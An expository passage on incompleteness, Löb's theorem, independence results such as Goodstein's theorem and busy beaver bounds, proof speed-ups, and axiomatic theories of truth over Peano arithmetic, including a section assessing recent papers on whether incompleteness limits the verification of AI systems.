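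In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency is enough for the first theorem too. He used a sentence R that amounts to "for every proof of R, there is a proof of not-R with a smaller code". If T were consistent and proved R, none of the finitely many smaller codes would belong to a proof of not-R. T could prove this case by case, and so would refute R. If T were consistent and refuted R, no proof of R would have a code as small as that refutation's. T could prove this in the same way, and so would prove R. Either way, T would be inconsistent after all.

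Gödel's first incompleteness theorem fails without its hypotheses. If we take every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom, we can prove or refute every sentence of arithmetic, but no program can recognize the axioms. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, proves or refutes every sentence in its language. Alfred Tarski showed that the usual first-order theory of the real numbers does the same. That theory has multiplication but cannot define which real numbers are whole numbers.

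### Löb's theorem

In 1955, Martin Löb answered a question about when a theory can prove that its own proofs are reliable. His theorem is that if T proves "Prov(φ) → φ", then T proves φ. The proof uses three facts about Prov, known as the derivability conditions, which hold for any T that meets the hypotheses of the second incompleteness theorem:

- **D1.** If T proves φ, then T proves Prov(φ).
- **D2.** T proves Prov(φ → ψ) → (Prov(φ) → Prov(ψ)).
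- **D3.** T proves Prov(φ) → Prov(Prov(φ)).

D1 holds because checking a given proof is a finite calculation. D2 holds because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ. D3 requires proving D1 inside T and is the hardest of the three to establish.

Assume that T proves Prov(φ) → φ. Let ψ be a sentence for which T proves "ψ if and only if (Prov(ψ) → φ)". The construction that gave G also gives such a sentence.

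| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ → (Prov(ψ) → φ) | choice of ψ |
| 2 | Prov(ψ → (Prov(ψ) → φ)) | D1 and line 1 |
| 3 | Prov(ψ) → Prov(Prov(ψ) → φ) | D2 and line 2 |
| 4 | Prov(Prov(ψ) → φ) → (Prov(Prov(ψ)) → Prov(φ)) | D2 |
| 5 | Prov(ψ) → Prov(Prov(ψ)) | D3 |
| 6 | Prov(ψ) → Prov(φ) | lines 3, 4 and 5 |
| 7 | Prov(ψ) → φ | line 6 and the assumption |
| 8 | ψ | line 7 and choice of ψ |
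| 9 | Prov(ψ) | D1 and line 8 |
| 10 | φ | lines 7 and 9 |

The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Let φ be 0 = 1. Since T proves 0 ≠ 1, the sentence Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to Con(T), the statement that T does not prove 0 = 1. So if T proved Con(T), it would also prove 0 = 1.

Löb's theorem applies to every sentence, including ordinary mathematical conjectures. ZFC proves "if ZFC proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture is true" only if ZFC proves Goldbach's conjecture, in which case the conditional is redundant. So a consistent theory like ZFC cannot prove, for every sentence, that the sentence is true if the theory proves it.

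For any particular number p, T can still prove "if p encodes a proof of φ, then φ". If p does encode such a proof, T proves φ, and if it doesn't, T proves that by calculation. But T cannot go from "some number encodes a proof of φ" to φ without having the number.

Suppose an AI system gives us a Lean proof that a Lean proof of φ exists, but not the proof of φ itself. If we believe that Lean's theory is 1-consistent, we can conclude that the proof of φ exists and that a long enough search would find it. But the 1-consistency of Lean's theory is not provable in that theory. Logicians can add it, or broader principles like it, as new axioms.

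### True statements that PA cannot prove

Gödel constructed his sentence G to be unprovable, but mathematicians have since found unprovable statements with more ordinary content. The best known for PA is Goodstein's theorem, which Reuben Goodstein published in 1944. It says that a particular kind of sequence reaches 0 from any starting number. The starting number is written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way, so 4 is 2². The first step replaces every base 2 with 3 and subtracts 1, which turns 4 into 3³ − 1 = 26. In base 3, 26 is 2×3² + 2×3 + 2. The second step replaces every base 3 with 4 and subtracts 1, which gives 41, and later steps use 5, 6 and so on.

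The sequence that starts at 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The one that starts at 4 also reaches 0, but the number of steps it takes has more than 121 million digits. One can prove that every sequence ends by replacing the base at each stage with the infinite ordinal ω. The first three terms of the second sequence, 4, 26 and 41, become ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 and ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base leaves the ordinal the same, subtracting 1 makes it smaller, and no sequence of ordinals decreases forever.

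This proof works in both ZFC and Lean's theory. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, because PA with the theorem added as an axiom proves Con(PA). For any single starting number, PA can prove that the sequence reaches 0, since that is a finite calculation.

Goodstein's theorem is equivalent to the claim that a short program halts on every input. FrenzyMath's *A Formalization at Large* (2026) describes another such program, a few lines long, which computes a function Richard Laver defined in 1992. The function's values at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1, 2 and 4, and its value at 4 is too large for any computer to store. Renrui Qi assumed I3, one of the strongest axioms about infinite sets that logicians have studied, and proved that PA cannot show that the program halts on every input. The FrenzyMath team repaired the proof while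 formalizing it in Lean.

### What ZFC leaves open

If ZFC is consistent, it does not prove Con(ZFC), although Lean's theory does. A less direct example involves Turing machines, simple model computers with a finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that halts when started on a blank tape.

For a large enough n, one of the n-state machines searches through all ZFC proofs and halts if it finds a contradiction. Suppose ZFC proved that BB(n) is some particular number b. Then ZFC could also prove, by calculation, that this machine is still running after b steps. It would follow that the machine never halts, so ZFC would prove Con(ZFC). Therefore, if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the value of BB(n).

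People have competed to make n as small as possible. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* traces the record from 7,910 states in 2016 to 432 in August 2025. The record fell four times in eleven days in October 2026, partly through work with ChatGPT and Claude. It reached 215 with a machine that Vladimir Reshetnikov found on 21 October. That machine searches proofs in ZF, but the result also holds for ZFC, because adding the axiom of choice doesn't change which machines one can prove never halt. A Rocq proof has established the value of BB(5), and although Rocq's theory is stronger than ZF, the proof uses nothing that ZF lacks. The smallest value that ZFC cannot determine is therefore in the range from BB(6) to BB(215), and Scott Aaronson conjectures that it is BB(20) or earlier.

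The same reasoning applies to other checkers. A 493-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZFC with arbitrarily large "subtle" cardinals, a theory stronger than Lean's. If that theory is consistent, Lean cannot determine BB(493). theHigherGeometer (2026) reports that in November 2026 someone used ChatGPT 6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that halts only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. New Foundations is about as strong as higher-order logic, so this result is relevant to HOL-based checkers but does not lower the record for ZFC.

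The continuum hypothesis says that every infinite set of real numbers has either as many members as the set of natural numbers or as many as the set of all real numbers. If ZFC is consistent, it can neither refute the hypothesis, as Gödel showed in the 1930s, nor prove it, as Paul Cohen showed in 1963. Adding Con(ZFC) as an axiom does not settle the hypothesis, and neither do the inaccessible cardinals in Lean's theory.

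This gap does not affect software. Gödel showed that the axiom of choice adds no new theorems of arithmetic, and the interpretation he used also makes the continuum hypothesis true. Adding the hypothesis to ZFC therefore yields no new theorems of arithmetic, including theorems about whether a program halts or returns the right answer.

### Which claims are likely to meet these limits

Some claims can always be settled. If a program halts on a given input, Robinson arithmetic proves that it does. It also settles any specification that covers finitely many inputs and a fixed number of steps, though the proof may be too long to write. Presburger arithmetic settles every claim that uses only addition and comparison of whole numbers, including many checks that a program stays within the bounds of an array.

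Most other specifications in practice are also safe, as far as anyone knows. A programmer who expects a sorting routine to work usually has a reason, which is usually an induction on the length of the list, and PA can carry that out. But PA may be unable to prove that a program always halts, even if the program runs fast on every input. For example, a program could loop forever if its input encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1 and otherwise halt at once. If PA is consistent, this program always halts, but PA cannot prove it, because the proof would give Con(PA). A developer can avoid the problem by adding a counter that stops the program after, say, 2ⁿ steps on an input of length n. PA can then prove that the new program halts on every input, and the answers stay the same if the original always finished within that limit.

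A specification is more likely to be unprovable from a fixed set of axioms if it is about proofs. If a checker accepts every valid proof in its theory, the claim "this checker never accepts a proof of 0 = 1" implies that the theory is consistent, so the theory cannot prove the claim. The same is true of the requirement that an AI system never act on a false theorem. One can still prove the weaker claim that the checker follows its rules.

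Undecidable statements, which the axioms can neither prove nor disprove, are common in set theory, which studies arbitrary infinite sets, and rare in number theory. Lean's axioms were enough to settle the problems that AI systems have solved in it, but that tells us little about the problems still open. A prover can succeed only where a proof exists, and when its search fails, we cannot tell whether the statement is undecidable or just hard.

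### How stronger axioms shorten proofs

A stronger theory can also shorten proofs of statements that a weaker theory already proves, as Gödel announced in 1936. Suppose T is a consistent theory containing basic arithmetic and S is a sentence that T does not prove. Then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of T has a proof of length n once S is added as an axiom, but no proof in T of length f(n) or less.

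Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later found a short proof. For any sentence φ, the theory T + S can prove "S or φ" by stating the axiom S and adding "or φ", so the length of this proof is about the length of φ. If f limited the saving, we could find out whether T proves "S or φ" by checking every possible T-proof up to a length that we can calculate. But T proves "S or φ" exactly when T + not-S proves φ. We would therefore have an algorithm that decides what T + not-S proves, and no consistent theory containing Robinson arithmetic has one.

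The sentences in this proof are artificial, and the theorem does not show that interesting theorems behave the same way. A result about colouring the plane so that points exactly one unit apart have different colours shows how they might. Gasarch (2026) explains in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* that the 2018 proof that four colours are not enough used a particular set of 1,581 points. OpenAI's 2026 proof that five are not enough, which also has a Lean version, uses measure theory instead of exhibiting such a set.

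A theorem of de Bruijn and Paul Erdős, which uses the axiom of choice, implies that some finite set of points also needs six colours. A very weak theory could prove the result by listing those points and ruling out every colouring with five colours. Nobody knows how many points that would take, so the elementary proof could be far too long to use.

Two sets of axioms can have the same theorems but different proof lengths, so a reader can sometimes get shorter proofs without having to believe anything new about numbers. *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* (Daoud and Pakhomov, 2026) compares two such sets for Presburger arithmetic. One includes induction. The other instead has, for each prime p, the axiom that every number leaves a remainder from 0 to p − 1 on division by p. One example is the sentence that every number can be divided, with a remainder, by every positive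 number up to 2^(2ⁿ). With induction, it has a proof whose length is at most polynomial in n. Without induction, any proof must include the axiom for some enormous prime, and for n = 10 that axiom alone has more than 2⁵¹² symbols.

### Do these theorems limit the verification of AI systems?

Several recent papers argue that incompleteness prevents us from verifying that advanced AI is safe. Majumdar (2026), in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, treats a growing AI system as a sequence of theories, each containing the one before. By Rosser's theorem, every theory in the sequence leaves some sentence undecided, and by Löb's theorem none can prove that all its own theorems are true. This is correct, but the undecided sentence may differ between theories, and a later theory can settle one that an earlier theory left open. The argument also does not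 estimate how often such sentences come up, so it is compatible with a system that solves every problem anyone gives it.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) measures the information in a string x by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. In the paper, x encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it must follow, and P(x) is the statement that the output complies with the policy.

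His theorem is that for any sound theory T and any large enough n, T never proves a statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". If it did, we could write a program that searches T's proofs for such a statement and prints the x in it. This program contains little more than the number n, which takes about log n digits, so for large n the program's length is less than n. But then K(x) is less than n, so T has proved something false.

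That proof is sound, but Hasan then concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case of high complexity. This does not follow, because a verifier only has to prove P(x), not that x is complex. Suppose the policy is that a car's stopping distance must be less than the gap ahead, and x includes a million bits of random sensor noise. T may be unable to prove that x is complex, but it can prove compliance by comparing two numbers. In general, if a program can test for compliance, even Robinson arithmetic proves P(x) for every compliant x.

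Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. This is sensible, but if his conclusion were right, many compliant outputs would have no such proof in the verifier's theory.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) starts from Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do. He concludes that no algorithm can certify every safe AI system and reject every unsafe one. He extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves and to AI supervisors that check other AI systems. He argues that a supervisor able to check a general system must itself be general and so needs its own supervisor, which leaves the highest one in any finite stack unchecked.

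"No verifier handles every system" does not imply "this system cannot be verified". Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, including ones written to defeat it. It does not prevent us from proving that one particular program is safe, and developers can choose to build a program that comes with a proof. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can check any single finite system, but notes that this would take too long in the worst case.

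Some programs are safe even though a given theory cannot prove it. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in ZFC and do something harmful only if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the program is harmless, but ZFC cannot prove that it is. To show that a real AI system's safety is unprovable in the same way, one would have to derive a statement like Con(ZFC) from its safety. Gumbau Mezquita's general theorems do not do that for any particular system.

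His claim about self-modification has the same problem. He argues that only a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. A counterexample is an update rule that depends on a program's output on input 0. If that output is 1, the new program always outputs 2; if it is 2, the new program always outputs 1; otherwise, the new program always outputs 100. A program counts as safe here if its output is a number below 100 on every input. This rule meets the conditions of his theorem, so no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the update preserves its safety status. Yet a system that starts by always outputting 1 will alternate between 1 and 2 forever, and a one-line induction proves that it stays safe.

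In his argument about supervisors, he assumes that they must be as capable as the systems they check. In his model, a weaker supervisor sees only how a system behaves on a limited set of inputs, so the system can misbehave on others. A proof checker instead checks a proof about the system's code, and such a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Finding the proof may take great ability, but a kernel as small as Peano Lab's can check it. For his theorem, he also assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself in ways that could make it unsafe, but developers can avoid building such supervisors.

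The system being checked can also keep changing if the checker accepts an update only with a proof that the new version is safe. Every version is safe as long as the theory is sound and the checker works. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that his theorem does not apply when a system restricts its updates so that a safe version never becomes an unsafe one, and he counts the restriction as a loss of generality. He is right that any stack of checks depends on trusting the last checker and its axioms, but so does a proof about a sorting program.

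Löb's theorem does cause trouble in one case, when a system considers replacing itself with a successor that acts only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. The obvious proof in T that the successor is safe needs the step "if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions that it already proves safe, and the system cannot know in advance which actions those will be. The system could instead look for a direct proof about how the successor chooses its actions, or use a theory stronger than T to approve the change.

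## Adding a truth predicate

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if PA proves φ, then φ" only when it already proves φ. The general claim "everything PA proves is true" can't even be stated in arithmetic, which has a formula for "provable in PA" but none for "true". To state it, logicians add a symbol T(x), read "x is the code of a true sentence", with axioms that govern its use. Some choices of axioms lead to no new theorems about numbers, while others that look just as harmless are enough to prove that PA is consistent.

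### Why arithmetic cannot define truth

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic holds of exactly the codes of the true arithmetical sentences. Suppose there were such a formula. Since substitution is mechanical, we could use it to write another formula, Sat(x, y), meaning "putting the number y into the formula with code x gives a true sentence". Let R(x) be the formula "not Sat(x, x)", and let r be its code. Then Sat(r, r) holds exactly when R(r) is true, by the meaning of Sat. But R(r) is true exactly when Sat(r, r) does not hold, by the definition of R. This is a contradiction, so no such formula exists. Enayat gives this version of the proof in *Tarskian truth theories over set theory* (2026) and notes its resemblance to Russell's paradox, about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves.

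Diagonal Argument's *Topics in Nonstandard Arithmetic 4* (2020) points out that the theorem is about the natural numbers, not any particular theory of them. Adding stronger axioms in the same language therefore does not make arithmetical truth definable, but moving to a richer language can. Set theory can define truth for arithmetic because the natural numbers form a set, but by the same argument it cannot define truth for all of its own sentences.

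PA can define truth for sentences of limited complexity. If a sentence has no quantifiers, like "2 + 2 = 4 or 0 = 1", we can calculate whether it is true. If it has the form "there are numbers x and y such that …", with no quantifiers after that, it is true when the rest of the sentence is true for some x and y. Each further switch between "there is" and "for every" adds one more quantifier to the definition. So for each n there is a formula Trueₙ such that PA proves "Trueₙ(φ) if and only if φ" for every sentence φ with at most n switches. These formulas get longer as n grows, and by Tarski's theorem no single formula can replace them all.

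Any one PA proof has finitely many lines, so some Trueₙ covers all of them, and PA can use it to show that this proof does not end in 0 = 1. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) uses this fact in a disputed argument that PA proves its own consistency. But the usual consistency sentence, Con(PA), is about all proofs, and no single Trueₙ covers them all.

### Equivalences for one sentence at a time

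The simplest axioms for T are the equivalences "T(φ) if and only if φ", one for each arithmetical sentence φ. PA with these axioms is known as TB, for "Tarski biconditionals".

The sentences φ must not contain T. Otherwise φ could be a sentence λ equivalent to "not T(λ)", as in the liar paradox, and "T(λ) if and only if λ" would be a contradiction. Leaving out only the equivalences that lead to contradictions is not enough, because others can make the theory prove false sentences. Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences gives a different λ for which PA proves "λ if and only if (T(λ) if and only if PA is inconsistent)". The equivalence "T(λ) if and only if λ" then holds exactly when PA is inconsistent. Adding it causes no contradiction, because PA cannot refute the claim that PA is inconsistent, but the resulting theory proves that false claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's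 *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) credits Vann McGee with showing, in 1992, that an equivalence of this kind can settle any arithmetical sentence that PA leaves open.

TB avoids this problem and is a conservative extension of PA, so every arithmetical sentence it proves is already a theorem of PA. A proof in TB uses only finitely many of the equivalences, say those for φ₁, …, φₖ. We can replace T throughout the proof with the formula "x is the code of φ₁ and φ₁, or x is the code of φ₂ and φ₂", and so on up to φₖ. PA proves all k equivalences for this formula, so the replacement gives a proof in PA. This still works if TB also includes induction for formulas that contain T, because the replacement turns them into ordinary arithmetical formulas.

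The same argument shows that TB proves little about truth. Tarski observed that the equivalences do not imply "for every sentence, either it or its negation is true". The formula that replaces T holds of at most k sentences, so it makes this claim false while keeping true all the equivalences used in the supposed proof.

### Compositional truth

To prove general facts about truth, we need axioms that cover all sentences at once. Tarski's definition of truth works out the truth of a sentence from the truth of its parts, and we can turn each clause of the definition into an axiom:

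- T(s = t) holds exactly when the terms s and t have the same value.
- T(not φ) holds exactly when T(φ) does not.
- T(φ or ψ) holds exactly when T(φ) or T(ψ) does, and similarly for "and".
- T(for every x, φ(x)) holds exactly when T(φ(n)) holds for every number n, and similarly for "there is".
- Replacing a term in a sentence with another of the same value, such as 2 + 2 with 4, does not affect whether the sentence is true.

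Logicians call PA with these axioms CT⁻. The minus sign means that induction still applies only to formulas without T. *The two halves of disjunctive correctness* (Cieśliński, Łełyk and Wcisło, 2021) includes the axiom about replacing terms, though many presentations leave it out. For any given arithmetical sentence φ, CT⁻ proves "T(φ) if and only if φ" by working up from the smallest parts of φ. It also proves that, for every arithmetical sentence, either the sentence or its negation is true.

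CT⁻ is also conservative over PA, but this is much harder to prove. We can't replace T with a formula that covers a finite list of sentences, because each axiom is about all sentences. Henryk Kotlarski, Stanisław Krajewski and Alistair Lachlan essentially proved the result in 1981 by studying unintended models of PA. Leigh (2018), in *Conservativity for theories of compositional truth via cut elimination*, works directly on proofs and corrects an error in Volker Halbach's earlier attempt. Leigh first rewrites a CT⁻ proof so that there is a fixed bound on the complexity of any sentence whose truth is derived and then used in the proof. The steps that use T can then be removed one after another.

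Some disjunctions are false in an obvious way, but CT⁻ cannot prove this in general. An example is the sentence "0 = 1 or 0 = 1 or … or 0 = 1", with k copies of 0 = 1. For each particular k, such as 2 or 1,000, CT⁻ proves that the sentence is not true, but it does not prove the general statement that no sentence of this form is true, whatever k is. The obvious proof is by induction on k, but the induction formula would contain T, and CT⁻ does not have induction for such formulas. In some unintended models of CT⁻, there is an infinite "number" k for which the sentence with k copies counts as true, although every disjunct is false.

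### Proving that PA is consistent

The theory CT adds induction for all formulas that contain T, and it proves Con(PA). The proof follows the same plan as the one in second-order arithmetic, with T in place of a set of true sentences. Lines in a proof can contain free variables, so call a line "correct" if every sentence we get by putting numbers in for its free variables is true. The argument in CT then goes as follows:

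1. The basic axioms, such as x + 0 = x, are correct by the clause for equations.
2. The induction axioms are correct. Suppose that T(φ(0)) holds and that T(φ(n)) implies T(φ(n + 1)) for every n. By induction on n, T(φ(n)) holds for every n, so "for every x, φ(x)" is true.
3. Logical axioms, such as "φ or not φ", are correct by the clauses for "or", "not" and so on.
4. If φ and "if φ then ψ" are both correct, so is ψ.
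5. If φ(x) is correct, so is "for every x, φ(x)", by the clause for "for every".
6. By induction on the number of lines, every line of every PA proof is correct.
7. The sentence 0 = 1 is not true, by the clause for equations, so no PA proof ends with it.

The argument twice uses induction for a formula containing T, once to show that PA's induction axioms are correct and once to go through the lines of a proof. CT⁻ does not have induction for such formulas, so it cannot carry out either step.

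CT⁻ remains conservative over PA even if we add the single axiom "all of PA's induction axioms are true", so it still cannot prove Con(PA). With this axiom, CT⁻ can prove that if the first n lines of a proof are correct, the next line is too. But concluding that all the lines are correct requires induction on a statement about truth, which the new axiom does not provide.

Set theory has a similar gap. Gödel–Bernays class theory (GB) extends ZF with classes, collections that may be too large to be sets, but proves nothing new about sets. In 1950, Andrzej Mostowski found a formula in GB's language that works as a truth predicate for each sentence of ZF. GB still does not prove Con(ZF). Enayat explains in *The Mostowski Bridge* (2025) that GB lacks the induction needed to show that all of ZF's theorems are true.

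If we add compositional truth and the axiom that logical reasoning preserves truth to ZF, the result is conservative, so to prove Con(ZF) we also need to assume that ZF's axioms are true. Over PA, the same additions are enough to prove Con(PA), because they imply that the induction axioms are true. From φ(0) and "φ(x) implies φ(x + 1) for every x", we can derive φ(n) in n short logical steps. If the starting sentences are true and logical reasoning preserves truth, then φ(n) is true for every n, as the induction axiom requires. No similar argument shows that ZF's replacement axioms are true.

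### How little induction is enough

The statement that a line is correct begins with an unbounded quantifier, "for every way of putting numbers in for the variables". Wcisło and Łełyk (2017) point out in *Notes on bounded induction for the compositional truth predicate* that the consistency proof therefore needs induction only for formulas that begin with one unbounded "for every".

CT0 has even less induction. It extends CT⁻ with induction for formulas that may contain T but whose quantifiers are all bounded, as in "for every x below y". In 1986, Kotlarski published a proof that CT0 proves every theorem of PA is true. About 25 years later, Richard Heck and Albert Visser independently found a gap in his argument. Kotlarski had treated every line of a proof as a sentence that is true or false, overlooking lines with free variables.

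Wcisło and Łełyk got around the problem by combining T with the partial truth predicates that arithmetic can already define. CT0 proves that all of PA's induction axioms are true, so induction holds for the property T(φ(x)) for any arithmetical formula φ(x), however long. Given a PA proof, we choose c larger than the complexity of any of its lines and take φ to be Trueₓ with x = c, the partial truth predicate for sentences up to that complexity. Applying T to this formula gives a second truth predicate that covers every line of the proof. Induction holds even for statements that put unbounded quantifiers on this predicate, because the clauses for T let us move those quantifiers inside the formula T is applied to, and so the induction on the lines of the proof works.

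With this method, they proved that CT0 has arithmetical theorems that PA lacks, and that a slightly modified version of CT0 proves that all of PA's theorems are true. Łełyk later showed that CT0 itself proves this too. CT0's arithmetical theorems are exactly those that can be proved from PA after some finite number of rounds of adding reflection principles. A reflection principle is an axiom that what a theory proves is true.

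### Long disjunctions

Enayat and Pakhomov (2018) found in *Truth, Disjunction, and Induction* that adding "disjunctive correctness" to CT⁻ gives exactly CT0, even though this axiom does not mention induction. Disjunctive correctness is the principle that a disjunction of any finite length is true if and only if at least one of its parts is true. CT⁻ already has this for disjunctions with two parts, but with the full principle it proves Con(PA). Some researchers had expected the principle to be conservative, and a 2011 working paper by Enayat and Visser had included a flawed proof that it was.

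Cieśliński and his colleagues then showed that one half of the principle, "a true disjunction has a true part", gives all of CT0. They have a short proof that this half allows a form of induction. Adding the other half, "a disjunction with a true part is true", gives no new arithmetical theorems.

Suppose we have a list of sentences φ₀, φ₁, …, φ꜀ in which φ₀ is true, and each sentence is true if the one before it is. We want to show that they are all true. Let ψ₀ be φ₀, and for each later j let ψⱼ be the sentence

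if not φⱼ, then (not ψ₀ or not ψ₁ or … or not ψⱼ₋₁).

We first show that every ψⱼ is true. ψ₀ is true by assumption. If some later ψⱼ were false, both φⱼ and the disjunction in brackets would be false. The bracketed disjunction consists of a shorter disjunction, ending at ψⱼ₋₂, followed by "or not ψⱼ₋₁", so the shorter disjunction would be false and ψⱼ₋₁ would be true. φⱼ₋₁ would also be false, since otherwise φⱼ would be true. But if ψⱼ₋₁ is true and φⱼ₋₁ is false, the shorter disjunction must be true, which is a contradiction. (When j = 1 there is no shorter disjunction, but ψ₀ is the same sentence as φ₀, so it cannot be true while φ₀ is false.) This part of the proof uses only the clauses of CT⁻ and no induction.

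Now suppose that some φⱼ is false. Since ψⱼ is true, the disjunction "not ψ₀ or … or not ψⱼ₋₁" is true. By the principle that a true disjunction has a true part, some ψᵢ is false. This contradicts what we have just shown, that every ψᵢ is true. So every φⱼ is true.

Other principles about truth are also equivalent to CT0. One is that every sentence derivable from true sentences in propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not") is true. So far, every natural extension of CT⁻ that researchers have studied is either conservative over PA or at least as strong as CT0. They have not yet settled the case of the axiom "every arithmetical sentence provable in propositional logic is true".

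### The strength of full induction

CT has more arithmetical theorems than CT0. Its arithmetical theorems are the same as those of ACA, a theory about numbers and sets of numbers. ACA has induction for all formulas in its language, and its main axiom is that any formula that does not quantify over sets defines a set of numbers.

CT can simulate ACA by using formulas in place of sets. Each set is replaced by the code of an arithmetical formula φ(x), and "n belongs to the set" is replaced by T(φ(n)). For example, the formula "there is a y such that x = y + y" stands for the set of even numbers. In the other direction, ACA proves by induction that for every n there is a set of the true sentences with complexity at most n, and together these sets define T.

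ACA is much weaker than full second-order arithmetic, where formulas that define sets may quantify over all sets of numbers. Moving from PA to CT therefore adds little strength compared with moving from PA to ZFC.

CT's truth predicate, T, covers only arithmetical sentences. Truth for sentences that contain T needs a second predicate, truth for sentences that contain the second needs a third, and so on. *Tightness and solidity in fragments of Peano Arithmetic* (2025) studies the resulting series of theories, which starts with PA and CT and adds one truth predicate at a time, each with full induction.

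### Is truth insubstantial?

Deflationists hold that "true" is only a useful device for saying things like "everything in her report is true" without repeating the report, and that truth has no deeper nature that could explain anything. In the late 1990s, Stewart Shapiro and Jeffrey Ketland argued that a deflationist's axioms for truth should then be conservative, since a notion with no content should not let us prove anything new about numbers. CT is not conservative over PA, because it proves that PA is consistent. Hartry Field replied that the new theorems come from induction. He argued that we accept induction for formulas containing T because of what the natural numbers are like, not because of anything special about truth.

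Enayat and Pakhomov's result makes Field's reply harder to defend, because disjunctive correctness appears to be purely about truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Kentaro Fujimoto used results of this kind in 2022 for a stronger argument against deflationism, which Leon Horsten, Guanglong Luo and Sam Roberts criticized in 2024. A deflationist can answer that the principle covers disjunctions of every finite length, so it depends on what the numbers are like, and that the proof with the sentences ψⱼ uses it in place of induction. *Models of Positive Truth* (Łełyk and Wcisło, 2018) distinguishes the test Shapiro and Ketland used, which is whether the theory proves no new theorems, from a stricter one, which is whether a truth predicate can be added to every model of PA without changing the model's numbers. CT⁻ passes only the weaker test. That is enough for determining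 which arithmetical sentences a checker could accept, but a philosopher may reasonably require the stricter one.

### Effects on the length of proofs

A truth predicate that proves nothing new about numbers may still make proofs shorter. How much it can help depends on the axioms:

| Theory | New theorems about numbers | Greatest speed-up over PA |
|---|---|---|
| TB | none | polynomial |
| CT⁻ | none | polynomial |
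| CT⁻ + "all induction axioms are true" | none | superexponential |
| CT0 | Con(PA) and others | more than any computable function |
| CT | all those of ACA | more than any computable function |

Enayat, Łełyk and Wcisło (2019) proved the result for CT⁻ in *Truth and Feasible Reducibility* by describing an algorithm that turns any CT⁻ proof of an arithmetical sentence into a PA proof in polynomial time. Someone who trusts only PA could therefore let an AI system write such proofs in CT⁻, then translate them and run the results through a PA checker. They would not have to trust anything more, but the CT⁻ proofs would not be dramatically shorter than PA proofs. For CT0 and CT, the entries follow from Gödel's speed-up theorem, because both theories prove a sentence that PA does not.

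Superexponential growth is the growth of a tower of 2s as more 2s are added. The first five values are 2, 2² = 4, 2⁴ = 16, 2¹⁶ = 65,536 and 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which has 19,729 digits. An example of how a conservative theory can shorten proofs this much uses the sentence "no PA proof of 0 = 1 has N symbols or fewer", where N is the value of a tower of n 2s. PA proves this sentence for each n, but results of Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák imply that its shortest PA proof has length at least some fixed root of N.

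CT⁻ with the axiom that all induction axioms are true allows a shortcut. Call a number k "safe" if every line of every PA proof with at most k symbols is correct. The theory proves that 0 is safe, and that k + 1 is safe if k is. It has no induction for this property, so it cannot prove that all numbers are safe, and proving that N is safe by adding 1 each time would take N steps.

We call k "very safe" if adding 2ᵏ to any safe number gives another safe number. Then 0 is very safe, because adding 2⁰ means adding 1. If k is very safe, so is k + 1, because adding 2ᵏ⁺¹ is the same as adding 2ᵏ twice. And if k is very safe, then 2ᵏ is safe, since it is 0 + 2ᵏ. We can repeat the definition as often as we like, with "very safe" in place of "safe". Each repetition adds another 2 to the tower we can prove safe, so we can reach N with a proof that is tiny compared to N.

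This shortcut fails in CT⁻ alone, which cannot prove that all of PA's induction axioms are true. It works in CT⁻ over a theory with finitely many axioms, such as GB, because the truth of each axiom follows from its own equivalence. Enayat and colleagues credit Martin Fischer with proving that compositional truth gives a superexponential speed-up over every such theory that contains enough arithmetic. These arguments use sentences about proofs, however, and do not show that a typical theorem about primes or programs would have a much shorter proof.

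### Why Lean gains nothing from truth for arithmetic

Adding CT's axioms to a checker for PA, such as Peano Lab, would let it accept theorems that it could not accept before. Adding them to Lean would not, because Lean can already define truth for arithmetic, by the recursion on formulas behind its proof of Con(PA). Suppose that `Fml` is a type whose objects are the formulas of PA, with "not", "or" and "there is" as the basic logical symbols. The function `v` gives each variable a number, and `val` calculates the value of a term:

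```lean
def Holds : Fml → (Nat → Nat) → Prop
  | .eq s t, v => s.val v = t.val v
  | .not a,  v => ¬ Holds a v
  | .or a b, v => Holds a v ∨ Holds b v
  | .ex i a, v => ∃ n : Nat,
      Holds a (fun j => if j = i then n else v j)
```

The four cases are Tarski's clauses. Under the last one, "there is an xᵢ such that a" holds if a holds for some number n in place of xᵢ. A definition by recursion can only calculate numbers in PA, but in Lean it can also return propositions, including ones like this that quantify over all numbers. Lean's induction rule applies to any property that Lean can express, including `Holds`, so Lean already proves every arithmetical theorem of CT.

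Bresolin and Mamino translate second-order arithmetic into Lean using the same clauses, plus two for quantifiers over sets of numbers. They consider the translation so direct that using Lean encourages people to think of a sentence and its translation as the same formula.

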